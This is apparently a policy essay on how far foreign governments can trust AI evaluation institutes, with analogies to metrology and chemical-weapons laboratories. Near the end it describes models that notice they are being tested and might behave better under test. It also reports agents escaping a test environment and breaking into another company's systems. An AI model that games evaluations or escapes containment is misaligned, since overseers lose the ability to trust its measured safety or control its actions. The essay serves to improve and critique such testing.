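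Shen (2026), a reporter at the South China Morning Post in Hong Kong, covered the result in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The article named the ministry each institute belonged to but did not suggest bias, and it presented the low score as a challenge to "Washington's brewing anxiety" about Chinese open-source AI. A finding that Kimi K3 is poor at cyberattacks is convenient for anyone who wants other countries to keep using the model. The article shows that a Chinese audience need not reject an American test when the result suits it, as the sceptics about procedure would predict, although one newspaper's report is not the Chinese government's view.

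A neutral reader would learn more from separate tests than from joint signatures. One useful comparison is already possible. CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, a model about four months older, which fits the gap of four to seven months that Britain's AI Security Institute found with its own tasks. That institute also planned to test Kimi K3 on those tasks once Moonshot released the weights, after which a laboratory in any country could do the same.

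### Who controlled the American center in 2026

CAISI's mandate was never neutral between countries. In May 2025, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House China Committee urged the Commerce Department to have the institute confront the threat from China's progress in AI (House China Committee, 2025). The center's focus areas, listed in a NIST briefing (2026), include tracking competition with China and shaping "the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI". Its current mandate from NIST also includes helping to ensure American "dominance" of international standards. A foreign official who reads these lines will correctly conclude that the center works for American industry as well as for American safety.

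In April 2026, the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had worked. The next director, Chris Fall, lasted three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting director.

Authority over the center also moved toward the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays an account in The Information, a technology news site, that in about April Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science policy office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help run the center. By October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House to report to the two men. ABC News reported in November that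 the center's staff were answering to the White House.

Independence matters abroad most clearly because a home government can control what its evaluator publishes. In June 2026 officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. NIST still lists three model assessments since then, all of Chinese models: Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Kimi K3.

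CAISI may have an innocent reason for leaving out results on American models. American companies let it test unreleased models on condition that it protects their secrets, while anyone can download GLM-5.2. But the effect on a foreign reader is the same whatever the motive. Transformer's sources confirm that CAISI has continued to test American models, so the published record omits results that exist. If CAISI found a serious fault in an American model in August, a ministry in Delhi would read about the faults in GLM-5.3 on CAISI's website, but not about that one.

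Some of the pressure for openness comes from inside American politics. In a letter included in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the center publish again. He argued on domestic grounds that the reports helped American researchers and warned businesses away from unsafe Chinese platforms.

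Presidential policy now determines even the center's vocabulary. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order behind the center's new name gives "Super Intelligence" the same legal definition as "artificial intelligence", so the new term changes nothing measurable. NIST's draft guide on uplift now refers to "SI-driven" uplift. A foreign scientist will see that the staff did not choose the term for its precision, and may wonder whether other decisions were also made for them.

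No one has shown that a political official changed a CAISI score. The documented interference concerns who leads CAISI, which subjects it covers and what it publishes. Each of these can distort what foreign governments learn, even if every published number is correct.

### The department that tests models can also block them

The executive order of 2 June 2026 shifted part of the testing to security agencies. According to Budd, it told the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to set up a "classified benchmarking process" for cyber abilities. The same officials decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Foreign cryptographers, most of whom will never see these assessments, are unlikely to take them on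 trust because they remember the random number generator that the NSA recommended to NIST.

The order also called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Both models returned on 1 July. OpenAI, at the government's request, at first limited the release of GPT-5.6. The forced withdrawal explains why an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, an American legal publication, described the outcome as a licensing system in practice.

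CAISI is part of the same department but had little to do with the decision, which depended much more on a contest between the President's advisers. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the model went offline, and that Fall received a briefing on what it could do. In a letter released by Representative Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress asked the department what "principled distinctions, if any" it drew between advanced models and how it evaluated them.

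CAISI measured and others decided, which in one way helps its credibility. Codex divides the work between scientists and governments in much the same way, but there everybody can read the scientists' assessment before the vote. The governments whose hospitals and companies used Mythos had no published finding to check the ban against, so they could not tell whether the US government had discovered a danger or was retaliating.

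The affair also makes critical findings about American companies harder to interpret, because such a finding is much weaker evidence that the tester is honest when the government is known to dislike the company. At least part of the White House would have welcomed a severe report on Anthropic in the summer of 2026.

Developers have to consider the same powers when they decide how much to show CAISI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the government test their models. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's directives. The department then removed its web page about the new agreements without explanation, according to Transformer. A company that shares an early version with CAISI hopes for useful advice, but it also gives evidence to a department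 that can take the finished product off the market. It may therefore share less, which would make the tests worse for everyone, including foreign readers of the results.

### Britain's institute and its dependence on developers

Like CAISI, the British institute is not at arm's length from its government, although it has more money, steadier management and, according to Transformer, more than three times the staff. In February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work towards threats such as weapons and cyberattacks, leaving out bias and freedom of speech. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director.

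These links give the institute influence in London and access to people who understand cyberattacks. But the Chinese government, and probably some friendlier ones, see a director from GCHQ much as they would see one from the NSA.

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that legislation would make the institute more independent of government by turning it into an arm's-length body, and would make developers' voluntary commitments binding. Two years later the institute is still a directorate of the science ministry, has no regulatory powers and depends on developers to let it test closed models before release.

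That dependence affects American and Chinese companies differently. If the institute publishes an embarrassing report on Kimi K3, Moonshot can't retaliate by withholding access, because anyone can download the weights. If the institute embarrasses OpenAI, the company may deliver its next model a week later or allow fewer days for testing. Even a team leader who doesn't favour American companies might word a February report more gently if the next access agreement is due in March.

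The record so far is better than that worry suggests. OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, and none that CAISI found. The institute is evidently looking for faults in the models it depends on, and the companies are willing to admit some of them. But the companies chose what to include, so a foreign official can't tell how many vulnerabilities they left out.

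If the institute had the legal power to demand access, as the EU's AI Office does, it would no longer depend on invitations from developers. That power would not reach a developer with no business in Britain, however, and Britain's market is smaller than Europe's. An easier step would be for the institute to publish its agreements with developers, including how much time it gets, which safeguards it may switch off and whether the company sees the report before the public. It could also publish an annual list of developers' refusals, which might make them more reluctant to refuse.

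### Paying for tests without choosing the tester

Evaluators also depend on whoever funds them. CAISI has about $15 million this year, a third of it from a loan, and a Congress or president who dislikes its work could easily let it shrink. Most private evaluators need paying clients, which are likely to be the companies they test.

A pooled fund would make an evaluation body less dependent on any one developer. If five developers each committed to paying £10 million a year for five years, none would supply more than a fifth of the money, and a developer that got a bad report in the second year would still have to pay in the third. Neither the developers nor any single government should control the fund's board, because whoever did could use the money to influence the evaluators. Foreign governments could also contribute, which would give them a reason to ask for access to the results.

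Licensing could keep private testers up to standard. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. CAISI would license and oversee private organisations that audit models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its advice. However, licensing does little to stop developers from seeking out a lenient auditor as long as they choose their own. If one of five licensed auditors is lenient, a developer that knows which one can hire it every year. If the fund assigns auditors by lot, the developer has a 20% chance of getting the lenient one in any year and a less than 1% chance of getting it three years in a row.

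Another bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's existing job into law and raise its funding to $20 million. This would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish the center quietly, but would not obviously stop one from choosing its director or withholding its reports. A rule requiring the center to publish every completed assessment within, say, 90 days and explain anything it removes would matter more to readers abroad than the extra money.

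Some proposals to strengthen CAISI would make it less credible abroad. Lawmakers have discussed moving it from the Commerce Department to the Department of Energy, War or State, partly because Commerce's main purpose, economic growth, could conflict with safety. That concern is reasonable, but few people in countries that are not American allies would believe a Department of War assessment of a Chinese model, even if the same staff ran the same tests.

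### Secret expertise

The case for staying close to government is stronger than it looks from outside. To judge whether a model's answer about a nerve agent would work, a tester needs someone who knows the correct answer, and many of those people work in weapons laboratories under secrecy laws. CAISI built some of its private benchmarks with other federal agencies, and its mandate is to develop test methods with the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies. The British institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. A charity in Geneva with pooled funding and no conflicts of interest on its board could not consult any of these people, and might report that a dangerous model was harmless because its own chemists did not recognise the danger in the model's answers.

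The government ties that make an evaluator more competent therefore also make it less credible abroad, but the conflict is greater for some tests than for others. Evaluators don't need a security clearance to measure whether an email can hijack an AI agent, how well a model writes software, or whose propaganda it repeats. A body outside government could run those tests. That would also relieve CAISI of measuring propaganda, the test foreigners have most reason to distrust. Tests that require classified knowledge would stay inside government, and each report would name the agencies that helped and who approved its release.

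This would leave foreign governments with the least independent evidence on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, where a wrong answer could do the most harm. They could ask another state with such expertise for a second opinion, but few states have it, and each has its own secrets and companies to protect.

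## Comparing laboratories and recognising each other's results

A second opinion from another country helps only if officials can tell whether the two laboratories agree and whether the second one is competent. Trade officials have worked on both problems for decades. For example, a Vietnamese manufacturer whose toasters have passed a safety test at home wants to avoid paying for the same test again in Chile, but Chile's regulator does not want to risk admitting dangerous toasters by relying on a laboratory it does not know.

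### What trade law asks of governments

Articles 5 to 9 of the TBT Agreement cover conformity assessment. Under Article 5, a government must treat foreign suppliers no worse than domestic ones, and may not test more strictly than necessary to be confident that a product complies. Articles 7 and 8 require central governments to take reasonable steps to get local authorities and private certifiers to follow similar rules. Under Article 9, governments should join international systems of conformity assessment where practicable. The IEC runs one such system for electrical goods, which lets a manufacturer use one set of test results in dozens of countries.

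Article 6 requires a government to accept foreign results "whenever possible", even if the foreign procedure differs from its own, provided it is satisfied that the procedure gives equivalent assurance. The two governments may first need to consult on whether the foreign laboratories have "adequate and enduring technical competence". Accreditation counts as a sign of competence. The importing government may also limit acceptance to results from laboratories that the exporting government has designated. Article 6 encourages governments to negotiate mutual recognition agreements, under which each accepts the other's results without repeating the tests.

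This duty is fairly weak, because the importing government decides whether it is satisfied. It also does little for AI evaluation at present. Article 6 covers tests of whether a product meets a requirement, and a report that a model completed 15% of hacking tasks does not show whether the model meets one. That could change in Europe, where the AI Act lets foreign bodies assess high-risk systems if their country has an agreement with the EU.

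### How a laboratory earns a foreign regulator's trust

Recognition of another laboratory's results usually begins with ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. A laboratory that follows it must show that its methods work, estimate the uncertainty of its results, keep records that would let someone repeat the work, and check its results against those of other laboratories. It must also look for threats to its impartiality and deal with them.

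An accreditation body then sends assessors to watch the staff at work and go through the records. It accredits the laboratory for particular tests, so accreditation for testing toasters doesn't cover testing X-ray machines.

Accreditation bodies also examine one another. A team from several countries visits an accreditor, observes some of its laboratory assessments, and returns at least every four years. Accreditors that pass can join an arrangement that the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation brought into force in 2001. Members treat laboratories accredited by other members as equivalent to those they accredit themselves. A Chilean official who has never seen a Vietnamese laboratory therefore has some reason to trust its results, because Vietnam's accreditor has assessed the laboratory and accreditors from other countries have watched Vietnam's accreditor work.

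Regulators have not signed this arrangement and can still refuse a report. Agreements between regulators can also take a long time to carry out, even between rich allies with similar rules. In 1998 the United States and the European Union agreed to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories, but the American regulator insisted on assessing each European country's inspectorate first. The work stalled for years, and the regulator approved the last of the 28 in July 2019, 21 years after the agreement.

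If an AI evaluation institute were accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, a foreign ministry would have good reason to think its staff tested carefully. The ministry would still not know whether the institute was independent, because a laboratory inside a government department can also be accredited.

### The metrology institutes' arrangement

National metrology institutes maintain their countries' measurement standards, such as those for mass and voltage. In October 1999 the directors of 38 countries' institutes signed the CIPM MRA, a mutual recognition arrangement named after the International Committee for Weights and Measures. NIST signed for the United States. About a hundred countries and economies now take part, including China, Russia, India and Brazil.

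Each institute lists the measurements it can make and how uncertain they are, and experts from other institutes review the list before it goes into a public database. The institutes also run comparisons, in which a coordinator circulates an object, such as a set of weights, and each institute measures it and reports a value and an uncertainty before seeing anyone else's. The coordinator then calculates a reference value, usually from the participants' own results, and publishes how far each institute's result was from it.

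If a result looks odd, the coordinator asks the institute to check its arithmetic without saying whether the figure was too high or too low, or by how much. Otherwise the institute could search for mistakes until its answer matched everyone else's, and the comparison would reveal nothing about its normal work.

Rival powers accept one another's measurements under this arrangement, which is some evidence that a good procedure can work across political divides. However, they have little reason to refuse, because every exporter benefits from a common kilogram and a discrepancy of a few micrograms doesn't affect any country's foreign policy.

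### Laboratories that must keep passing

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a harder job, because its results can incriminate a government. It sends samples to designated laboratories in member states including the United States, Russia, China and India.

To gain and keep that status, a laboratory must take regular proficiency tests. In each test, it has 15 days to identify undisclosed chemicals in the samples it receives. It fails outright if it reports a relevant chemical that is not there. A laboratory needs three A grades, or two As and a B, in three consecutive tests, and the OPCW suspends laboratories whose results fall below this standard.

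When inspectors send real samples away for analysis, at least two designated laboratories must examine them. The OPCW also sends control samples, some clean and some containing chemicals its staff have added, without telling the laboratories which are which.

After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, designated laboratories in this system confirmed Britain's identification of the poison. Russia's foreign minister then announced that a Swiss laboratory had found a different agent, BZ. The OPCW explained that its staff had put a precursor of BZ into a control sample to check the laboratory's work. The laboratory had passed this check, which Russia was using to discredit the finding.

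Governments friendly to Britain had not waited for the laboratory results either. More than twenty expelled Russian diplomats over two weeks before the OPCW reported. This supports the sceptics' view that power and alliances decide whether governments accept a finding, at least for the governments most involved. The OPCW's procedure was probably more useful to governments that had not taken sides, since it gave them stronger evidence than Britain's word.

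### When two results agree

Laboratories that have measured the same thing often use an agreement score:

E = |x₁ − x₂| / √(U₁² + U₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two results, and U₁ and U₂ are their expanded uncertainties, each about two standard errors. A score of up to 1 counts as agreement. If the laboratories differ only by chance, they will score above 1 about 5% of the time.

Suppose two AI institutes test the same model on separate random samples of 200 tasks and find success rates of 42% and 51%. The standard error of a success rate *p* on *n* tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is about 3.5 percentage points for each institute. Each U is twice that, or about 7 points.

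E = 9 / √(7.0² + 7.1²) ≈ 0.91

The institutes' results agree, but only narrowly. If they had found the same two rates with 400 tasks each, the uncertainties would shrink to about 5 points and E would rise to 1.28, so the 9-point gap would need an explanation.

The score therefore makes it easier for careless laboratories to agree. If one institute solves 6 of 20 tasks (30%) and another solves 11 of 20 (55%), E is only about 0.83, which still counts as agreement. A recognition arrangement for AI tests would need to cap the uncertainty as well as the score. An institute needs about 1,100 tasks to get U down to 3 percentage points for a success rate near 50%.

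The formula also assumes that the two sets of errors are independent, which is wrong if both institutes use the same tasks. Both results then depend on the same mix of easy and hard tasks, so chance in the selection of tasks no longer explains much of the gap. Suppose the two institutes ran the same 200 tasks and again got totals of 84 and 102.

| | Second institute's run succeeds | Second institute's run fails |
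|---|---|---|
| **First institute's run succeeds** | 80 | 4 |
| **First institute's run fails** | 22 | 94 |

The runs differ on only 26 tasks, and the second institute did better on 22 of them. If the two set-ups were equally good, a split this uneven would happen about once in 1,900 tries. The institutes' results clearly disagree, although the formula for separate samples gives 0.91, which counts as a pass. A paired comparison also identifies the 26 tasks whose transcripts the institutes can read to find the cause.

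### The Network's three joint tests

The Network has run three joint tests, all mainly to improve methods and not to rate models.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Mathematics, reading and general knowledge | Safeguards in different languages; cyberattacks | Agents that leak information or commit fraud; cyberattacks |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2; Mistral Large alone for cyber | Two unnamed agents; two other unnamed models for cyber |
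| Languages | English, plus one benchmark in 14 languages | Ten; English and Korean in the main cyber runs | Nine for leaks and fraud |
| Size | Three public benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language; 40 cyber tasks and 13,000 cyber prompts, ten attempts each | 156 tasks per language; 119 cyber tasks, ten attempts each in the standard set-up |

The first exercise came closest to a comparison between laboratories. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one model on the same public questions. They knew the questions were too easy for them to learn much about the model, but they wanted to see whether their results would match.

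| Institute | GSM8K, school mathematics (% correct) | SQuAD 2.0, reading (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

All three institutes had shown the model eight worked examples before each mathematics question, and Singapore and the United States had used the same eight. The mathematics scores still differed by more than five points. The teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to how their software extracted the final answer and how long they let the model reason. Singapore's score on the same model then rose by 6.3 points.

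The report does not define its ± figures, but they match one standard error on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions. If the figures are standard errors, E between Singapore's first score and the American score was about 3.3, a clear disagreement. After the correction, the British and American scores, which the report calls aligned, had an E of about 1.0, which is at the limit. Because the questions were identical, only a paired comparison could show whether a real difference remained.

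Debugging together was sensible in a pilot, but it meant that Singapore corrected its figure after learning what the others had found, which is the opposite of what metrologists do. The report does publish the original score, which better shows what Singapore would have given a foreign reader if it had worked alone.

The reading scores, by contrast, differed because the institutes gave the model different instructions. SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that the passage does not answer, and its F1 score combines how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer it includes. The Americans told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other two institutes gave it basic ones. The American score was more than nine points above the British one, with an E of at least 9. No institute had made a mistake. Both countries reported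 a SQuAD score, but Britain measured roughly what the model does with simple instructions, while the United States measured what it can do with good ones.

### Translation and judgement

The second test added languages, which introduced two new sources of disagreement. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes produced over 6,000 translated prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and ways to get past safeguards. Two AI models answered the prompts, a third judged the answers, and people then checked its verdicts. On average, people found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's.

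Translation or local law sometimes changed what a prompt tested. One English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, while the Malay version used a word for "copy", which sounds more innocent. Another prompt was meant to test misuse and relied on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* being under copyright, but its copyright in Canada had expired in 2016. The Canadian annotator was judging the Cantonese answers by the law and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so the request had become harmless.

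The AI judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu ones, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. In one set of 400 Japanese answers from each model, people found 111 answers unacceptable. The judge flagged only 52 of those, and none that people had accepted. An institute that relied on this judge would have reported that the models were considerably safer in Japanese than people judged them to be.

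Human judgments were also an imperfect reference. Korea's four reviewers often disagreed, and sometimes changed their own minds on a second reading. Japan's annotators could see which model had written an answer and what the judge had decided, which may have swayed them. Annotators also marked many Telugu answers harmless because the answers had nothing to do with the question, so an incompetent model could appear safe.

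Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems to see whether the computing set-up affected the results. This was a chance to compare laboratories directly, but the findings do not show their figures alongside Singapore's.

According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), members agreed on the prompts and a common software tool for the cyber strand before they began, which made the results quicker to review than in the pilot. Britain ran all the main evaluations, so the strand could not show whether another institute would have got the same results.

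### Agents, broken tasks and a contradictory summary

The third test examined agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger agent behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average across languages, and the smaller one in about 23%. Two AI judges scored the transcripts. One disagreed with people on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%.

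Some of this disagreement was over what counts as safe. Several agents started on a malicious request and then stopped to ask for clarification. Human judges usually failed them for starting, while some AI judges passed them for not finishing. Institutes can reduce such disputes by agreeing on examples in advance, as long as they also agree on what the user is allowed to ask. The institutes found it hard to say, for instance, whether an agent should send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

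In the cyber strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on tasks in which an agent searches for a hidden piece of text. The three laboratories checked that their basic set-ups matched, then each varied different settings. The statistical analysis pools their runs, so it shows which settings matter but not how closely the laboratories agreed.

Small changes to the prompts and tools had no significant effect. Models solved almost nothing extra with a computing budget of 5 million tokens (the fragments of text they process) instead of 2.5 million. Temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, did matter for one model, whose scores on one benchmark fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest settings.

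The report is inconsistent about which model this was. In its statistical analysis, Model E got worse at high temperatures and Model F did not, but its summary of key findings reverses them. A ministry that read only the summary would choose the wrong settings. A second laboratory repeating the test would soon notice the error, so tests are worth repeating even when everyone involved is honest.

Chance also affected the results. On the easier benchmark, the models solved about half of the tasks (49% for Model E and 57% for Model F) on some attempts and failed them on others under the same settings. Two institutes that each ran every task once could therefore easily get different lists of solved tasks. Averaging over repeated attempts helped, but the gain levelled off after about five.

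Some tasks were also broken. One prompt referred to "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's, though a stronger model might have worked around many of these faults.

Seah and colleagues suggest that evaluators consider excluding tasks that repeatedly fail for such reasons. Laboratories would have to agree on the rule. Suppose a model succeeds in 450 of 790 attempts, and 100 of the failures come from ten faulty tasks. An institute that keeps the faulty tasks would report a success rate of 57%, while one that drops them would report 65%.

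No later joint test is on record. The Network has turned to written guidance, and the AI Security Institute expects its next work to focus on agents. Guidance should remove some of the differences that the joint tests exposed, but several institutes would have to run the same model in another round of testing, without seeing one another's results, to find out how many remain.

### What metrology has and AI lacks

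Metrologists can compare laboratories by sending the same weight to each one, and can be fairly sure that it hasn't changed along the way. Open-weight models are almost as suitable for comparisons, because institutes can compare hashes to confirm that they have identical files. However, according to the pilot's report, results can still depend on the hardware and on whether an institute runs a compressed version. Closed models are much less suitable, because the developer can change them between one institute's test and the next.

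Published reports do not always make clear which model was tested. Vij and colleagues name their two models, Gemma 2 and Mistral Large, but do not say which got which score. They give the size of both as 20–30 billion parameters, which fits Gemma 2, but the open-weight Mistral Large has 123 billion. The July report names none of its models. Anonymity was reasonable because the tests were not meant to rate products, but it prevents outsiders from repeating the tests.

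AI evaluators also lack reference values. The organisers of a chemical proficiency test know what they put in the sample, but nobody knows the true rate at which a model will help a fraudster. Institutes could still build something similar to a control sample. A coordinator could train an open model to comply with a secret set of 60 out of 200 harmless stand-in requests and refuse the rest. After checking that the training had worked, the coordinator would send every institute this model and an unaltered one. An institute that reported 90 compliant answers from the trained model would have a scoring problem. This would test how well institutes run and score models, but not whether their questions represent real dangers.

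Finally, AI evaluation has no agreed unit like the kilogram, and a success rate means little unless the reader knows which tasks were used. With the original prompts, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on one cyber benchmark and 10.5% on the other. Both figures measure "cyber ability", but the choice of benchmark changed the result far more than any setting the institutes tried. CAISI's ability scale is an attempt at a common unit, but it also depends on which benchmarks are chosen.

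### Models that notice the test

AI models may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, whereas a weight behaves the same way on a laboratory scale as in a shop. In the July 2025 test, some agents appeared to realise that their surroundings were simulated. In English, this happened in at least two cases for one agent and five for the other. One agent, asked to invent a person and apply for an American social security number, did so and described the task as an exercise that demonstrated how to generate fake information.

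If that agent would have refused a request it identified as real, the test may have made it look more dangerous than it was. A model with the goal of passing would instead behave better when it detected a test. Newer models are better at detecting tests, so the problem has probably grown since 2025.

Suppose a model behaves safely 95% of the time when it recognises a test and 60% of the time when it does not. One institute uses a realistic environment, which the model recognises as a test in 20% of tasks, and reports a safety rate of 67%. Another uses a cruder environment, which the model recognises in 80% of tasks, and reports 88%. Officials might suspect one of the institutes of bias, even though both reported their results accurately.

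It would be worse if both institutes used the crude environment. Both would report about 88% and their agreement score would be excellent, but a government that relied on them would be buying a model that behaves safely 60% of the time in ordinary use.

The AI Security Institute recommends realistic tasks and tools, partly to make models less likely to notice that they are being tested. Institutes could also build their test environments separately, so that the environments do not all share the same telltale flaws, and report how often the model mentioned being tested. A low count would be only mild reassurance, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it.

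## National institutes, a network or an international body

Accreditation and joint tests can show a foreign official that a laboratory is competent, but an official who distrusts the laboratory's owner may still prefer a body that no single country controls. In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission asked the UN's members to explore creating one.

### The argument for a body that many states own

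A national institute has a stake in its results because its government wants some companies to do better than others. The argument for an institute owned jointly by many governments is that no single government's stake would have much influence, so readers would believe the results more readily.

Foreign governments have good reason to doubt the neutrality of a national institute in the United States, whose center has a mandate to promote American AI abroad, or in China. They have less reason to doubt one in a country without a leading developer. A Kenyan institute might look fairly neutral between an American model and a Chinese one while still belonging to its government, although Kenya's government also has lenders and allies to consider.

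Whether the second premise holds depends on how many separate interests the owners have, which may be far fewer than the number of owners. Suppose a board can change a report by majority vote, and each government on it has a 30% chance of wanting the report to condemn a certain model whatever the tests show. As in the earlier examples, an honest test is right 90% of the time and the reader starts at even odds.

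| Who can change the report | Chance that they force an "unsafe" report | Reader's belief that the model is unsafe after an "unsafe" report |
|---|---|---|
| One government | 30% | 0.72 |
| 15 governments in blocs of eight and seven | 30% | 0.72 |
| 15 governments in three equal blocs | 22% | 0.76 |
| 15 governments that decide separately | 5% | 0.86 |

If fifteen governments jointly own an evaluation body but vote in blocs of eight and seven, the larger bloc wins every vote, and joint ownership is no better than ownership by one government. Joint ownership helps only if the members decide their votes independently, or if the rules bar the board from any involvement in the findings.

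A powerful member can also force out an international body's staff. In April 2002, under pressure from the United States, members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) voted 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to dismiss its first director-general, José Bustani. The United States paid more than a fifth of the OPCW's budget. American officials alleged mismanagement, while Bustani blamed his efforts to bring Iraq into the organisation, which would have sent inspectors there. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. The OPCW had well over a hundred members at the time, but this did not protect its director.

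### Forty experts and a divided committee

The third premise, that readers believe a body with many owners, has been partly tested at the UN. In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted without a vote the terms of reference for a scientific panel on AI, according to a voting record from the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (2025). The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may come from the same country. They review existing research and do not test models.

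The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 over American objections, as WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. They include two Chinese experts, one of whom heads an AI research institute in Shanghai. Ukraine abstained because the members also include Andrei Neznamov, a Russian specialist in AI regulation. He is one of 40 members, so Ukraine had little to fear if dilution works as the argument assumes. Ukraine may have been protesting against Russia more than judging the panel, but a body with worldwide membership gives hostile states occasions for such protests.

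In November 2026 Russia brought a draft resolution on AI to the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development matters. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-authored it, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). The fairly mild text endorsed the UN as a venue for talks on how civilian AI can serve development. It also covered support for the panel and for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to all UN members. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, though Russian outlets gave 42 abstentions. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

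The objections were mostly about process. Ireland, on behalf of the European Union, said the draft broke with an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before talks there had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Britain said the vote showed a lack of consensus. The United States objected to the substance, saying the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.

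Support was also qualified. Mexico voted yes but wanted the Assembly to respect the mandates it had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured funding for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the next Dialogue.

*Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports Russian deputy ambassador Dmitry Chumakov's claim that Western countries had used various pretexts to delay decisions. Anyone sceptical of the procedural objection would suspect the same. Norway had helped to lead the September call for a possible international institution, yet it voted against Russia's text two months later. That may be because Russia wrote the text, or because it did prejudge other talks. The procedural explanation would be more convincing if Mexico had introduced the same draft and Norway had still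 voted no.

Either way, a testing body created by this sort of majority would start badly, because the 57 opponents included the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, which have several of the laboratories the body would most need. Codex has survived adopting a drug limit by a margin of two votes, but it was already long established by then.

### What leaders and developers asked for in September

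The appeal *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) appeared on the Finnish president's website on 21 September, and the Dutch government published it the next day. Its signatories made three requests.

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in all regions have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation".
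3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross agreed thresholds of capability.

The leaders did not say who would do the trusted evaluation or what would make it trusted. A government could meet the second request by building a laboratory in Nairobi, or by sending Kenya reliable reports from London. The third request is also cautious, since "enable verification" could mean a right to inspect companies or only a common format for their reports.

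Eleven of the first 20 countries were European, but Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates also signed. The biggest gaps were the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India, which had not signed by 22 September, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Only half of the Network's ten members were on the first list. More countries joined later, but a testing body would still depend on the consent of the United States and China, where most leading models come from.

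On 23 September the UN Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. France called the meeting after several incidents over the summer. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment in July and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, told the ambassadors that leading companies admitted their products posed catastrophic risks but offered no convincing technical solutions.

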